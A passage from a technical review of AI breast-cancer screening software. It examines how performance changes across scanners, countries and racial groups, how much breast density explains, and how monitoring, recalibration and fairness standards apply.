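The prototypes showed brighter tissue in the first set, and the researchers correctly identified density as the main difference. They also noticed that the less dense breasts were larger. The result was the same on five resampled versions of the data. The test was easy because more than half of each set came from a category that the other lacked. With images from two real hospitals, the network could just as easily separate them by scanner.

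Other methods correct the scores directly. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which recalibrates a tool after a change of scanner or image-processing software without needing to know which women have cancer. It adjusts the new scores so that their distribution matches the old one. For example, it changes a score higher than 95% of the new scores to the score that was higher than 95% of the old ones.

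This works if only the images have changed. If the women have changed too, the method removes real differences along with the scanner's effect. Roschewitz and colleagues later noted that this kind of correction fails when the cancer rate changes. A population with twice as many cancers should have more women flagged, but alignment would keep the share flagged the same. Similarly, in a denser population, alignment would in effect raise the cut-off to cancel the rise in false alarms, and the AI would miss more cancers without anyone having decided to accept that. A clinic should therefore find out why the scores have shifted before it corrects them.

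### Monitoring after launch

Scanners, software and patients change over time, so a cut-off that was right at first can become unsuitable. A change in the share of women flagged is the quickest warning, because measuring it requires no cancer outcomes. If a tool's false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.2%, as in the move to a population with 81% dense breasts, about 1,300 examinations would usually be enough to detect the rise. Detecting the matching fall in sensitivity, from 85% to 78%, would take about 220 cancers, or some 37,000 examinations, and the interval cancers would take two or three years to appear.

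A stable flagged share does not prove that the tool still finds cancers. More false alarms can offset a drop in true detections, and when cancers are few, that drop barely changes the total. Kelly and colleagues used the flagged share as a stand-in for accuracy only because no outcomes were available after two weeks. They found large swings from week to week, and two months of data from two services were too little to compare groups of women reliably. They recommend checking several measures over different periods and combining recent weeks into rolling windows.

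Breaking the flagged share down by density category and machine helps find the cause of a change. If the overall share rises but stays constant within every category on every machine, the density mix has changed, and reweighting applies. If it rises in all categories on one machine, that machine or its software is the more likely cause. The programme then needs a new cut-off for that machine or should stop using the AI on it, as Blum and colleagues consider for cases like the Philips machine.

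Regulatory approval does not replace these checks. The Swiss product carries the CE mark, which the European Union requires for medical devices, and its licence covered all three machines, yet neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first how differently it scored images from each one. Kelly and colleagues call for regulation that supports continuous monitoring, including predetermined change control plans. In these plans, the developer and regulator agree in advance which changes the developer may make after approval and how it will test them, so a new cut-off need not require a new approval.

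## What happened when systems were moved to new populations

When a clinic adopts software from another country, the scanners, the women's ages, the time between screens and the way researchers count cancers usually differ along with the mix of breast densities. Several research teams have tested existing systems on women from another country or health system, and most found that accuracy fell. Some recorded breast density but rarely used it to explain the drop.

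### Early failures in Los Angeles and South Australia

*External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) tested an ensemble, which combines the scores of 11 models into one, on women screened at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The models came from a public competition, where teams had trained them on 144,231 mammograms from a health provider in Washington state. The organisers had also checked the ensemble on Swedish women. A larger share of the women in Washington and Sweden were White than at UCLA, where the figure was about 59%. The ensemble's AUC was 0.90 in Washington, 0.92 in Sweden and 0.85 at UCLA.

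Hsu and colleagues compared the ensemble with UCLA's radiologists at two cut-offs, one matching the radiologists' specificity and the other their sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 82.6% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble, at the radiologists' specificity | 54.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble, at the radiologists' sensitivity | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The ensemble had to raise 303 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer to find as many cancers as the radiologists, compared with 70 for the radiologists.

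All three sites used Hologic machines and counted a cancer if a doctor diagnosed it within 12 months, but the women's medical histories differed. About 6% of the UCLA examinations were of women who had already had breast cancer, a group largely missing from the data behind most of the models. Surgical scars can look like tumours. In these women, the ensemble combined with the radiologist's verdict had a sensitivity of 59.6%, compared with 85.0% for the radiologist alone.

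Density cannot explain why the ensemble did so much worse than the radiologists, because both read mammograms of the same women. The radiologists' sensitivity was 68.5% in dense breasts and 85.7% in non-dense ones. With that 17-point gap, overall sensitivity would fall by only about 3.5 points if 20 more of every 100 women with cancer had dense breasts. Hsu and colleagues do not compare the density mix at UCLA with those in Washington and Sweden, so the actual effect of any difference is unknown.

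*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) recounts another early failure, involving an open model from New York University (NYU). The model's AUC fell from 0.83 at NYU to 0.76 in South Australia's screening programme. The AUC of a version that also used maps of suspicious areas fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

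Further training on mammograms from about 4,500 local women raised the simpler version's score to 0.82. Training the same network from scratch on those mammograms gave only 0.66, so most of what the model had learned in New York was still useful in Australia. The New York images came from Siemens and Hologic machines, and the Australian ones came from Sectra and Philips machines. Australian programmes do not routinely record density, so the test could not measure its effect.

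### What larger training sets changed

Developers have since trained systems on far more images. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a new NYU system trained on 496,832 examinations and an improved version trained on 768,493. The team tested both on outside datasets, alongside GMIC, an earlier open model from NYU. The table gives the breast-level AUCs.

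| Dataset | GMIC | New system | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.943 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| United Kingdom | 0.832 | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| Atlanta, US | 0.782 | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| China | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| US, scanned film | 0.610 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

These datasets contain only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. On similar images from New York, the improved version had an AUC of 0.934, so it did slightly better in Britain and Sweden than at home. The Swedish test was easier than real screening because it included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The lowest score was for American women whose mammograms were on film, which the training data did not include.

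The extra training data improved the results significantly in Sweden, Britain and Atlanta but made no difference in China. One possible reason is that the Chinese test was harder. Its images came from hospitals, 1,310 of its 1,774 examinations showed cancer, and biopsies had confirmed the benign findings too. The system therefore had to distinguish cancers from other lumps more often than from healthy tissue. Another possible reason is that the Chinese images have features that are rare in New York, where about 5% of the women in the training data were recorded as Asian. Density could be one of those features, but the Chinese dataset has no density grades, as Gabbualoy and colleagues point out.

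### How a change of scanner can look like a change of population

Akyüz, Katircioglu-Öztürk and colleagues (2025), in *DoSReMC*, tested GMIC on images from Turkey, Vietnam and Sweden. Its AUC was 0.91 in Sweden but 0.55 in Vietnam and 0.52 in Turkey, barely above chance. They traced much of the loss to batch normalisation, a step that many neural networks repeat after each layer to keep their internal signals on a common scale:

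output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is a signal, μ and σ are its average and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During training, the program calculates μ and σ from each small batch of images. It also keeps a running average of both, which the finished network uses for every new image.

Those stored values can be wrong for another scanner. Suppose a signal averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 on the training images, but averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 on images from a new machine. A spot with a signal of 80 is two standard deviations above the new machine's average, but normalizing it with the stored values gives (80 − 100)/20 = −1, so the next layer receives a below-average value. Recalculating μ and σ from the new images gives the correct value, (80 − 60)/10 = 2.

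Akyüz and colleagues tried this recalculation and then several kinds of retraining. In one experiment they also deliberately changed the scale of the pixel values. The table gives the AUCs.

| | Turkey | Vietnam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMIC, unchanged | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| μ and σ recalculated on the new images | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Pixel values rescaled | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Pixel values rescaled, μ and σ recalculated | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
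| Whole network retrained on Turkish images | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Whole network retrained on Vietnamese images | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Normalisation and final layers retrained on both | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus unlabelled Swedish images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The rescaling experiment is the most informative for density because it changed only the pixel values. The Swedish women, their tumours and their breast density stayed the same, but the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.53. Recalculating μ and σ raised it to 0.86. A system can therefore lose accuracy in another country entirely because of differences in pixel values.

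The method that gives the paper its name retrains only the normalisation layers and the final layers, which combine the signals into a score, and leaves the layers that recognise shapes and textures unchanged. On Turkish images alone, this reached 0.82, compared with 0.83 for retraining the whole network. The last row of the table adds the technique that Nguyen and colleagues used to keep a network's internal signals from revealing breast density. Here the technique hides whether an image is Swedish, and it requires Swedish images but not their diagnoses.

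Every retrained version did worse in Sweden than the original model, because it lost some of what it had learned about images like the Swedish ones. A hospital group that retrains its software for one site should therefore test it again at the others.

The three tests were small, with 212 to 352 images each, and the scanner was not the only difference between them. The Turkish images came from GE machines, most of the Vietnamese ones from Siemens and all the Swedish ones from Hologic. The Turkish and Vietnamese tests compared suspected or proven cancers with benign findings, while the Swedish test compared cancers with any examination without cancer. The Vietnamese labels came from radiologists' ratings, not biopsies.

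Differences in breast density do not match the pattern of failure. Akyüz and colleagues report that 41% of the examinations graded for density in the Turkish archive were dense, close to the share among White women in the American consortium. In the Vietnamese dataset the share is about 90%, according to *Landmark Regression with Attention U-Net for Assessing Breast Positioning Quality*. If density were the main cause, GMIC should have done much better in Turkey than in Vietnam, but it failed in both. After retraining on local images, the AUCs were also similar, at 0.83 and 0.80.

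### Tests in Asia

Gabbualoy and colleagues trained five networks on CBIS-DDSM, an American collection of film mammograms, and tested those that learned the task on datasets from China, India and Britain. ResNet-50, a standard network, had an AUC of 0.867 on CBIS-DDSM, 0.630 on the British dataset, 0.568 on the Chinese and 0.547 on the Indian. Networks pretrained on large collections of mammograms sometimes did somewhat better, but the highest AUC in any of the three countries was 0.681. With the cut-off at 95% specificity, ResNet-50's sensitivity fell from 46.5% on CBIS-DDSM to between 10.7% and 14.1% on the other datasets.

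The scanners, the sources of the labels and the women all changed at once. The Chinese images are digital, the British ones are on film, and the Indian ones are mixed. The Indian and British datasets use an older three-step density scale, and only the American one has grades from A to D. On the American dataset, ResNet-50's AUC was 0.842 for extremely dense breasts (category D), 0.025 below its overall figure. If density had the same effect elsewhere, moving to a dataset made up entirely of extremely dense breasts would lower the AUC by about a tenth of the observed losses, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.32.

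*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* (2026) reports a better result from Japan, in a group where 65% of women had dense breasts. The software's sensitivity was 84% and its specificity 89%, close to the 82% and 90% from earlier tests of the same product, mainly on women outside Japan. However, the Japanese figures exclude cancers that radiologists found hard to see. Dense tissue hides such cancers, so the test cannot show that the software remains accurate in a denser population. The Japanese test also used a different version of the product.

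The evidence from Pakistan is much weaker. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-assisted Mammography in Breast Cancer Detection*, a hospital in Peshawar trained a network on two public collections and tested it on its own patients. After further training on local mammograms, sensitivity rose from 37% to 74% and specificity fell from 73% to 69%. The test set had only 40 patients, and the reported accuracy of 71.67% does not give a whole number of correct answers for either the 40 patients or their 80 images.

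Density probably did not cause the failure in Peshawar. Only 24% of the hospital's 200 patients had dense breasts, compared with 49% of the CBIS-DDSM images that Gabbualoy and colleagues used for testing. The hospital also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which probably erased many of the specks of calcium that 53% of its cancer patients had.

Developers in Asia have also built systems for their own populations. *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* describes a Japanese system whose accuracy was about the same at every breast density and on every make of scanner. It was trained and tested on Japanese women, so the result does not show how it would perform in other populations.

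The best evidence on the opposite move, from Asia to the West, comes from American and Swedish tests of software from Lunit, a South Korean company. The Korean cohort has no comparable AUC, so it can't be used to measure a loss in performance. It is also impossible to tell from a company's home country whose mammograms it used for training.

In the Mexican comparison, a commercial product's density grades matched radiologists' grades poorly, but this does not show how well the product finds cancer. None of the tests described here took place in Africa. Results for Black women in the United States cannot substitute for tests in Africa, because the machines, the women's ages and the size of tumours at diagnosis may all differ.

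### Four risk tools in eastern England

Tools that predict future cancer have also been moved between countries. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four of them on 112,621 British mammograms on which radiologists had seen no cancer. Within five years, 1,225 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The tools were Mirai, which American academics trained on Hologic images from Boston, and products from iCAD, ScreenPoint Medical and Google. Agreements with the companies barred Rothwell and colleagues from disclosing which result belonged to which tool.

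| | All | Philips machines | GE machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| DL-3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

These AUCs are lower than those of detection tools, but predicting a cancer that may not exist yet is harder than finding one. They are similar to the results of earlier tests of the same tools. Of the four tools, only DL-3 had an AUC that differed significantly between machines. Each machine was at a different site, but both sites are in the same region and invite women aged 50 to 70 every three years, so the women were probably similar. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of the scanner.

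Rothwell and colleagues had density grades for only one year of the Philips data, with 170 future cancers, and knew the ethnicity of fewer than 30% of the women. Even so, the density results show that the best tool could differ between populations. Among the 14% of women each tool scored highest, DL-1 found 53% of the future cancers in dense breasts and 30% of those in non-dense breasts, while DL-2 found 37% and 38%, respectively.

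If both tools kept these rates, DL-1 would find more cancers than DL-2 wherever more than about 36% of the women with future cancers had dense breasts, and fewer where the share was lower. If 81% had dense breasts, DL-1 would find 48% of the cancers and DL-2 would find 37%. If 20% did, they would find 34% and 38%. This is only a rough guide, because the counts are small and the scores that make up the top 14% would change with the population. But the best tool in a British comparison may not be the best one for patients at a clinic in East Asia.

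Some clinics now check a tool on their own records before they use it. For *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers ran Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms from the population served by a safety-net health system (one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay). They set the cut-off at the top 10% of scores, where they expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 women.

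### How much of the loss is due to density

Density explains little of the large losses in performance. AUCs near 0.5 occurred in Turkey, where the density mix is similar to the American one, and in Sweden after only a change in pixel values. Where researchers measured the effect of density in a system's home population, it was about a tenth the size of the loss abroad. Scanner differences, film, image processing and the choice of comparison group are more likely causes.

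The smaller losses of well-trained systems are harder to explain. The improved NYU system's AUC was 0.04 lower in China than on comparable images in the United States. In British Columbia, a commercial system's AUC was 0.09 lower in category D than in C, so density alone could explain a loss of 0.04 at a hospital where many women have extremely dense breasts. The difference between benign lumps and healthy tissue could also explain it, and the Chinese data cannot separate the two effects.

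Density may also matter more as the other problems are solved. A clinic can correct for a different scanner by recalculating a few averages or moving a cut-off, but these corrections won't reveal a tumour that dense tissue hides.

### A study that would isolate density

Researchers could measure the contribution of density by running the same unchanged software in two populations and splitting the difference in sensitivity into two parts:

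due to density mix = Σ (new share − old share) × (average of old and new sensitivity)

due to everything else = Σ (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) × (average of old and new share)

Both sums run over the density categories, and each share is the proportion of women with cancer who are in that category. The two parts add up exactly to the total change. The following results are hypothetical.

| | Not dense | Dense | Overall sensitivity |
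|---|---|---|---|
| Old population: share of cancers | 65% | 35% | |
| Old population: sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 84.8% |
| New population: share of cancers | 19% | 81% | |
| New population: sensitivity | 86% | 69% | 72.2% |

Sensitivity fell by 12.5 points. The share of dense breasts rose by 46 points, and sensitivity was on average 16 points lower in dense breasts, so the change in density mix accounts for 0.46 × 16, or about 7 points. The other 5 points come from lower sensitivity within both the dense and non-dense groups, which a change in the share of dense breasts cannot cause. Using all four density categories would be better than using two, because women with dense breasts in the new population may be more often in category D than in C.

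The calculation is only as good as the data behind it, so the study would need several safeguards:

- Both populations should include women examined on each of two scanner models, which makes four groups. A difference between populations on the same model cannot be due to the make of scanner.
- One program should grade density on all the images.
- The women should be of similar ages, since age alone distorted the cut-off in the Swedish simulation by Schurz and colleagues, and should have had a similar number of earlier screens.
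- Researchers should follow all the women for the same length of time and count interval cancers, because leaving them out removes most of the hidden tumours.
- Radiologists should read the same mammograms. If their sensitivity falls as much as the software's within a category, the tumours there are probably harder to see.
- The developer should not have trained the software on images from either population. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) met this condition by testing four models on a Swedish dataset that none of their developers had used.

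Clinics that replace their machines offer a cheaper way to measure the scanner's effect. Many women will have one mammogram from the old machine and another from the new one a few years later, when their density has changed only slightly. Comparing women of different ethnic groups at a single clinic keeps the scanner the same but does not show what happens when the whole health system changes.

The study would have to be large. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% within one density category would again take about 290 cancers in each population. If only 19% of cancers in the denser population are in non-dense breasts, researchers would need about 1,500 cancers there, or some 250,000 examinations at 6 cancers per 1,000. In the other population, where 35% of cancers are in dense breasts, they would need about 830 cancers, or 140,000 examinations. Using two scanner models and all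 four density categories would raise these numbers further. National programmes are big enough, and Korea's already records a density category for millions of women. But a radiologist at each centre assigns that category, so the researchers would first have to regrade the images with a single program.

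## Density and unequal performance between racial and ethnic groups

Comparing racial and ethnic groups within one health system removes much of what confounds comparisons between countries, because women who attend the same clinics share machines, radiologists and software. The groups still differ in density, and in the American consortium 66% of Asian women and 37% of Black women have dense breasts. If software finds a smaller share of the cancers in one group than in another, density may explain all, part or none of the gap, and differences in density can also hide a gap.

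### Splitting a gap between two groups

Suppose the same software reads the mammograms of two hypothetical groups, X and Y.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in dense breasts | 40% | 66% |
| Sensitivity, non-dense breasts | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, dense breasts | 75% | 70% |
| Overall sensitivity | 84.0% | 76.8% |

Overall sensitivity is 7.2 points lower in group Y than in group X. If the software were as sensitive in group Y as in group X at each density, Y's overall sensitivity, with its own density mix, would be 0.34 × 90% + 0.66 × 75%, or 80.1%. That is still 3.9 points below group X, because Y's density mix is different. The other 3.3 points of the gap (0.66 × 5) come from the software's lower sensitivity in group Y at equal density.

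The split depends on which group's sensitivities are used as the reference. Using Y's instead, the density mix accounts for 5.2 points and performance for 2.0. The averaging formula for comparing two countries gives the midpoint, 4.55 and 2.65. Researchers who publish only one of these splits should state which one they chose.

Better training or a better cut-off might remove the performance part. The density part would remain until the software, or another test, found tumours in dense breasts as reliably as in fatty ones. The performance part could also arise without a fault in the software, if Group Y's dense breasts are more often extremely dense or its tumours are smaller.

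The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose only 30% of the cancers in group Z are in dense breasts, and the software finds 88.5% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 73.5% in dense ones. Both figures are 1.5 points lower than in group X, but overall sensitivity is 84.0% in both groups, so a comparison that ignored density would not show these differences.

### False positives in Atlanta

*Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography* (Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, 2023) includes both density and race in its analysis. The journal version is *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cut 52,444 patches out of mammograms in EMBED, the Emory University collection. Just under half were regions that a radiologist had marked for further tests.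 The researchers sampled the rest from normal tissue, matching the marked regions on race, density and other characteristics.

The researchers trained a network to tell marked patches from normal ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.975 on patches from 5,404 other women. They used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changes the odds of an error while holding the others fixed. The false positive rates below are calculated from the study's counts and accuracy figures.

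| Category | Normal patches tested | False positive rate | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,355 | 4.5% | 1 |
| B | 2,594 | 5.8% | 1.33 |
| C | 3,043 | 10.0% | 2.41 |
| D | 256 | 15.1% | 3.86 |

Woo and colleagues also give risk ratios of 1.89 for category C and 2.49 for category D, but these are too low. Converting an odds ratio to a risk ratio requires the error rate in the reference category, which is 4.5%. The published figures instead fit a value of about 19%, which is the share of correctly classified normal patches that came from category A. Using 4.5% gives risk ratios of about 2.3 and 3.4.

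Race made much less difference. The network wrongly flagged 7.5% of normal patches from both Black and White women. After adjustment for density and age, the odds were 11% higher for Black women, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% lower to 34% higher. The adjusted figure is higher than the crude one because the Black women had less dense breasts. In category C, the false positive rates work out to about 10.6% for Black women and 9.7% for White women. The difference in density may have hidden a small gap in the overall rates, or the gap may be due to chance.

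Zhang and colleagues conclude that "race is not the primary driver of performance degradation", and the evidence supports this for false positives. They also point out that many differences between groups stopped being significant after adjustment, but part of that change comes from the statistical method. The unadjusted tests treated 200 resampled versions of one test set as new data, so tiny differences produced p-values below 0.001.

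The study provides much weaker evidence about missed cancers. Density had no significant effect on how many marked regions the network missed, but only 118 of the 6,142 marked regions were cancers. The test also left out tumours hidden by dense tissue, because radiologists had to see a region to mark it. The network missed 8.2% of marked regions in White women and 6.9% in Black women, but after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. It missed 19% of regions with architectural distortion, a pulling or twisting of the tissue that radiologists also find hard to see.

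### False positives from commercial products

Tests of commercial products are less reassuring about race. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran software approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on three-dimensional mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. The study used nearly 5,000 mammograms, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2024). Black women were about 50% more likely than White women to get a false positive, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Women with extremely dense breasts had 2.8 times the odds of a falsely high risk score, compared with women with fatty breasts.

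Density cannot explain the higher false positive rate in Black women, because they have dense breasts less often than White women. If the rate were 4% in non-dense breasts and 8% in dense ones, as in the earlier example, the consortium's density distributions would give overall rates of 5.8% for White women and 5.5% for Black women. Some other factor must have raised the rate in Black women by more than enough to offset this difference.

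*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) found a similar pattern in women who had had breast surgery or a biopsy. Among women with a metal clip from a biopsy but no surgery, the software gave a falsely high score to 6.1% of White women and 9.8% of other women. Among women who had had surgery, the rates were 6.5% and 8.6%. False alarms were not more common in dense breasts, and in the clip group they were less common (6.6%, compared with 8.9% in non-dense breasts). Women with false alarms were on average almost four years older than those without, so age may account for part of the racial difference.

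Breast size is another possible cause. Gastounioti, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) report in *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* that a Philadelphia hospital took more than the usual four images of Black women more often than of White women, mainly because their breasts were larger. A tool that scores every image and keeps the highest score would have more chances to raise a false alarm. Nobody has shown that this explains the results of Nguyen and colleagues.

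A smaller study, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by race, ethnicity, age or density among 202 patients whose mammograms had led to a biopsy. With so few patients, the study could have missed a large difference.

### Risk ranking and cancer detection by race

Gastounioti and colleagues tested ProFound AI Risk, an iCAD tool that estimates a woman's chance of breast cancer in the next two years. Its developers had trained it on Swedish women. Their Philadelphia study included 176 women who developed cancer between three months and two years after a clear mammogram, and 4,963 women who did not.

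The overall AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 in Sweden. It was 0.67 in White women and 0.70 in Black women, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.20). It was also similar in non-dense breasts (0.67) and dense ones (0.69). The researchers compared the tool with the Gail model, a questionnaire that uses age, family history and earlier biopsies, but only in women with complete answers.

| | Women with cancer | AUC, AI tool | AUC, Gail model |
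|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| White | 78 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Black | 80 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The Gail model performed worst for Black women, ranking them by breast cancer risk no better than chance, so the AI tool improved on it most in this group.

Even when AUCs are equal, a common cut-off can lead to unequal treatment, because one group's scores may be lower overall. That could happen to Black women, since percent density is one of the tool's inputs. The researchers could not check whether the predicted risks were accurate in either group, because they followed the women for only about a year on average.

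The largest American evidence on detection comes from the ASSURE study, which *Nature Health* published in November 2025. Allegretto reports in *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* that DeepHealth made the study's software and employs its lead researcher, Edgar Wakelin. DeepHealth belongs to RadNet, which runs imaging clinics, according to The ASCO Post.

The software marks suspicious spots while a radiologist reads the mammogram. It then sends mammograms with a possible missed finding to a breast specialist for a second look. Ng, Louis and colleagues (2025) split the results by density in *Increasing cancer detection in dense breasts*, a conference abstract on the company's website. They compared 307,692 examinations from before the change with 208,891 from after it, at 109 sites in four states. The recall figures below are calculated from their results.

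| | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: cancers found per 1,000 | 5.04 | 6.18 | +1.14 |
| Dense: women recalled per 1,000 | 137 | 145 | +8 |
| Not dense: cancers found per 1,000 | 4.21 | 5.10 | +0.89 |
| Not dense: women recalled per 1,000 | 79 | 84 | +5 |

Cancer detection rose by 23% in dense breasts and 21% in non-dense ones. For each additional cancer found, there were about six more false alarms among women with dense breasts and about five more among women with non-dense breasts.

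The company also claims consistent benefits across racial and ethnic groups, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (2025). Without a count of interval cancers, a consistent rise in the cancer detection rate does not show that sensitivity is equal across these groups. The study also compared two periods instead of randomising women, so the women screened in the second period may have differed from those in the first.

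### Three standards of fairness

The first standard of fairness is equal sensitivity across groups. A missed cancer harms a woman whether density or poor training caused the miss, so this standard counts the whole 7.2-point gap between groups X and Y as a problem. However, a clinic can meet the standard by lowering the software's sensitivity for group X, without helping either group.

Equal sensitivity within each density category is the better test of the software, because it compares women whose tumours should be about equally hard to see and so leaves out the part of the gap that masking causes for any reader. By this standard, only the 3.3 points from worse performance at equal density are a problem. But the standard can be too lenient, because if every developer met it and did nothing more, women in groups with denser breasts would still have more of their cancers missed.

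The third standard, equal benefit, compares each group's results with AI to its results before AI. It fits a clinic's decision about whether to replace its current practice. By this standard, a tool that helps every group equally is fair even if a gap between groups remains, so the standard can preserve an old inequality. The result also depends on whether gains are measured in relative or absolute terms. In ASSURE, the relative gains in cancer detection were nearly the same for dense and non-dense breasts, but the absolute gain per 1,000 women was 28% larger for dense breasts.

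The first two standards conflict whenever density mixes differ. If sensitivity is equal within each category, the overall gap is

difference in dense share × (sensitivity in non-dense breasts − sensitivity in dense breasts)

For groups X and Y, this gap is 0.26 × 15, or 3.9 points. It is zero only if the groups have the same density mix or the software does equally well in dense and non-dense breasts. The table shows the results for X and Y under different policies. It assumes that women with and without cancer have the same density mix, that the false positive rate starts at 4% in non-dense breasts and 8% in dense ones, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

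| Policy | Sensitivity, X | Sensitivity, Y | False positive rate, X | False positive rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.0% | 76.8% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Better software for Y's dense breasts, so that they match X's | 84.0% | 80.1% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| The same, plus a lower cut-off for Y's dense breasts | 84.0% | 84.0% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| Better software, plus a lower cut-off for all dense breasts | 90.0% | 90.0% | 10.9% | 15.4% |

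In the third row, the software finds 81% of cancers in Y's dense breasts and 75% in X's, so women with equally dense breasts get different treatment because of their group. The clinic would also need to record each woman's race or ethnicity and decide what to do with women who belong to more than one group. The last row meets both standards without using race, but it roughly doubles the false alarms in both groups, and group Y gets more of them. Using another test to find hidden tumours would avoid this trade-off.

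*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, a 2025 conference paper by Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, uses two formal measures of unequal performance between groups. The equal opportunity difference is the sensitivity in one group minus the sensitivity in another. The average odds difference adds the difference in false positive rates. The second measure can mislead because the two differences can cancel. If one group has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and another has 80% and 15%, the differences are 10 and −10 percentage points, which sum to 0, although the first group has the better rate in both cases.

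Germani and colleagues applied these measures to foundation models, which are large networks trained on a broad collection of images for other teams to reuse. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of five such models, leaving the models themselves unchanged, and used ten mammography datasets from countries including China, Egypt, Lebanon and the United States. The best model's average F1 score for distinguishing healthy, benign and malignant cases was 0.73 on the dataset used to train the classifier and 0.32 on the others. Training the classifier on all the datasets together gave 0.65.

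The study then tested a method that gives more weight during training to whichever dataset has the worst results. For grading density, it raised the F1 score from 0.59 to 0.66 and halved the spread between datasets. For diagnosis, it lowered the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.57 and did not make the results more even. The remaining gaps were largest for the least common densities, A and D, and for the youngest and oldest women. The study compared datasets, densities and ages but not races, so it cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of the hospital or scanner.

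### Density as a gateway to extra imaging

Ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can find tumours that dense tissue hides on a mammogram. Scanning every woman would be expensive and cause many false alarms, so programmes have to choose whom to scan. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends MRI for women with dense breasts, and the American College of Radiology recommends it for those who want extra screening, according to *Protocol for a pragmatic stepped wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*. About 7.4% of American women aged 40 to 74, or five million, have extremely dense breasts.

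A rule that selects women by breast density selects some groups far more often than others. In the American consortium, a rule covering only category D would select Asian women about four times as often as Black women.

A 2023 Pennsylvania law requires insurers to cover extra imaging for women in category D, and for women in category C who have another risk factor, such as a lifetime cancer risk above 20%. Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion*, applied these criteria to 68,478 women who had mammograms at a Philadelphia hospital system. They estimated lifetime risk with the Gail model and counted women without a risk score as low risk. They did not apply the law's other criteria, such as family history on its own.

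The shares in the table are calculated from the study's counts. A missed cancer is one diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30,081 | 38,397 |
| Category D | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Category C | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| Eligible, among women in C | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Eligible overall | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Missed cancers | 35 | 17 |
| Missed cancers in eligible women | 10 | 0 |
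| Missed cancers in dense breasts | 26 | 9 |

White women were eligible more often than Black women, by 61 per 1,000. This gap can be split by the same method as a gap in sensitivity. If Black women in category C had qualified as often as White women in C, the gap would have been 48 per 1,000, all of it due to density. The remaining gap of about 14 per 1,000 comes from the risk score, which was above 20% for very few Black women. After adjustment for age and density, White women had 11 times the odds of being eligible that Black women had. A 45-year-old woman in category C had about a 12% chance of qualifying if she was White and a 1% chance if she was Black.

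The rule would have covered 29% of the missed cancers in White women and none of those in Black women (p = 0.04). If all women with dense breasts had qualified, it would have covered 74% in White women and 53% in Black women, a difference that could be due to chance. But 40% of White women and 20% of Black women with clear mammograms would then have been eligible, and clinics would have had to scan about 370 White women or 650 Black women for each missed cancer covered.

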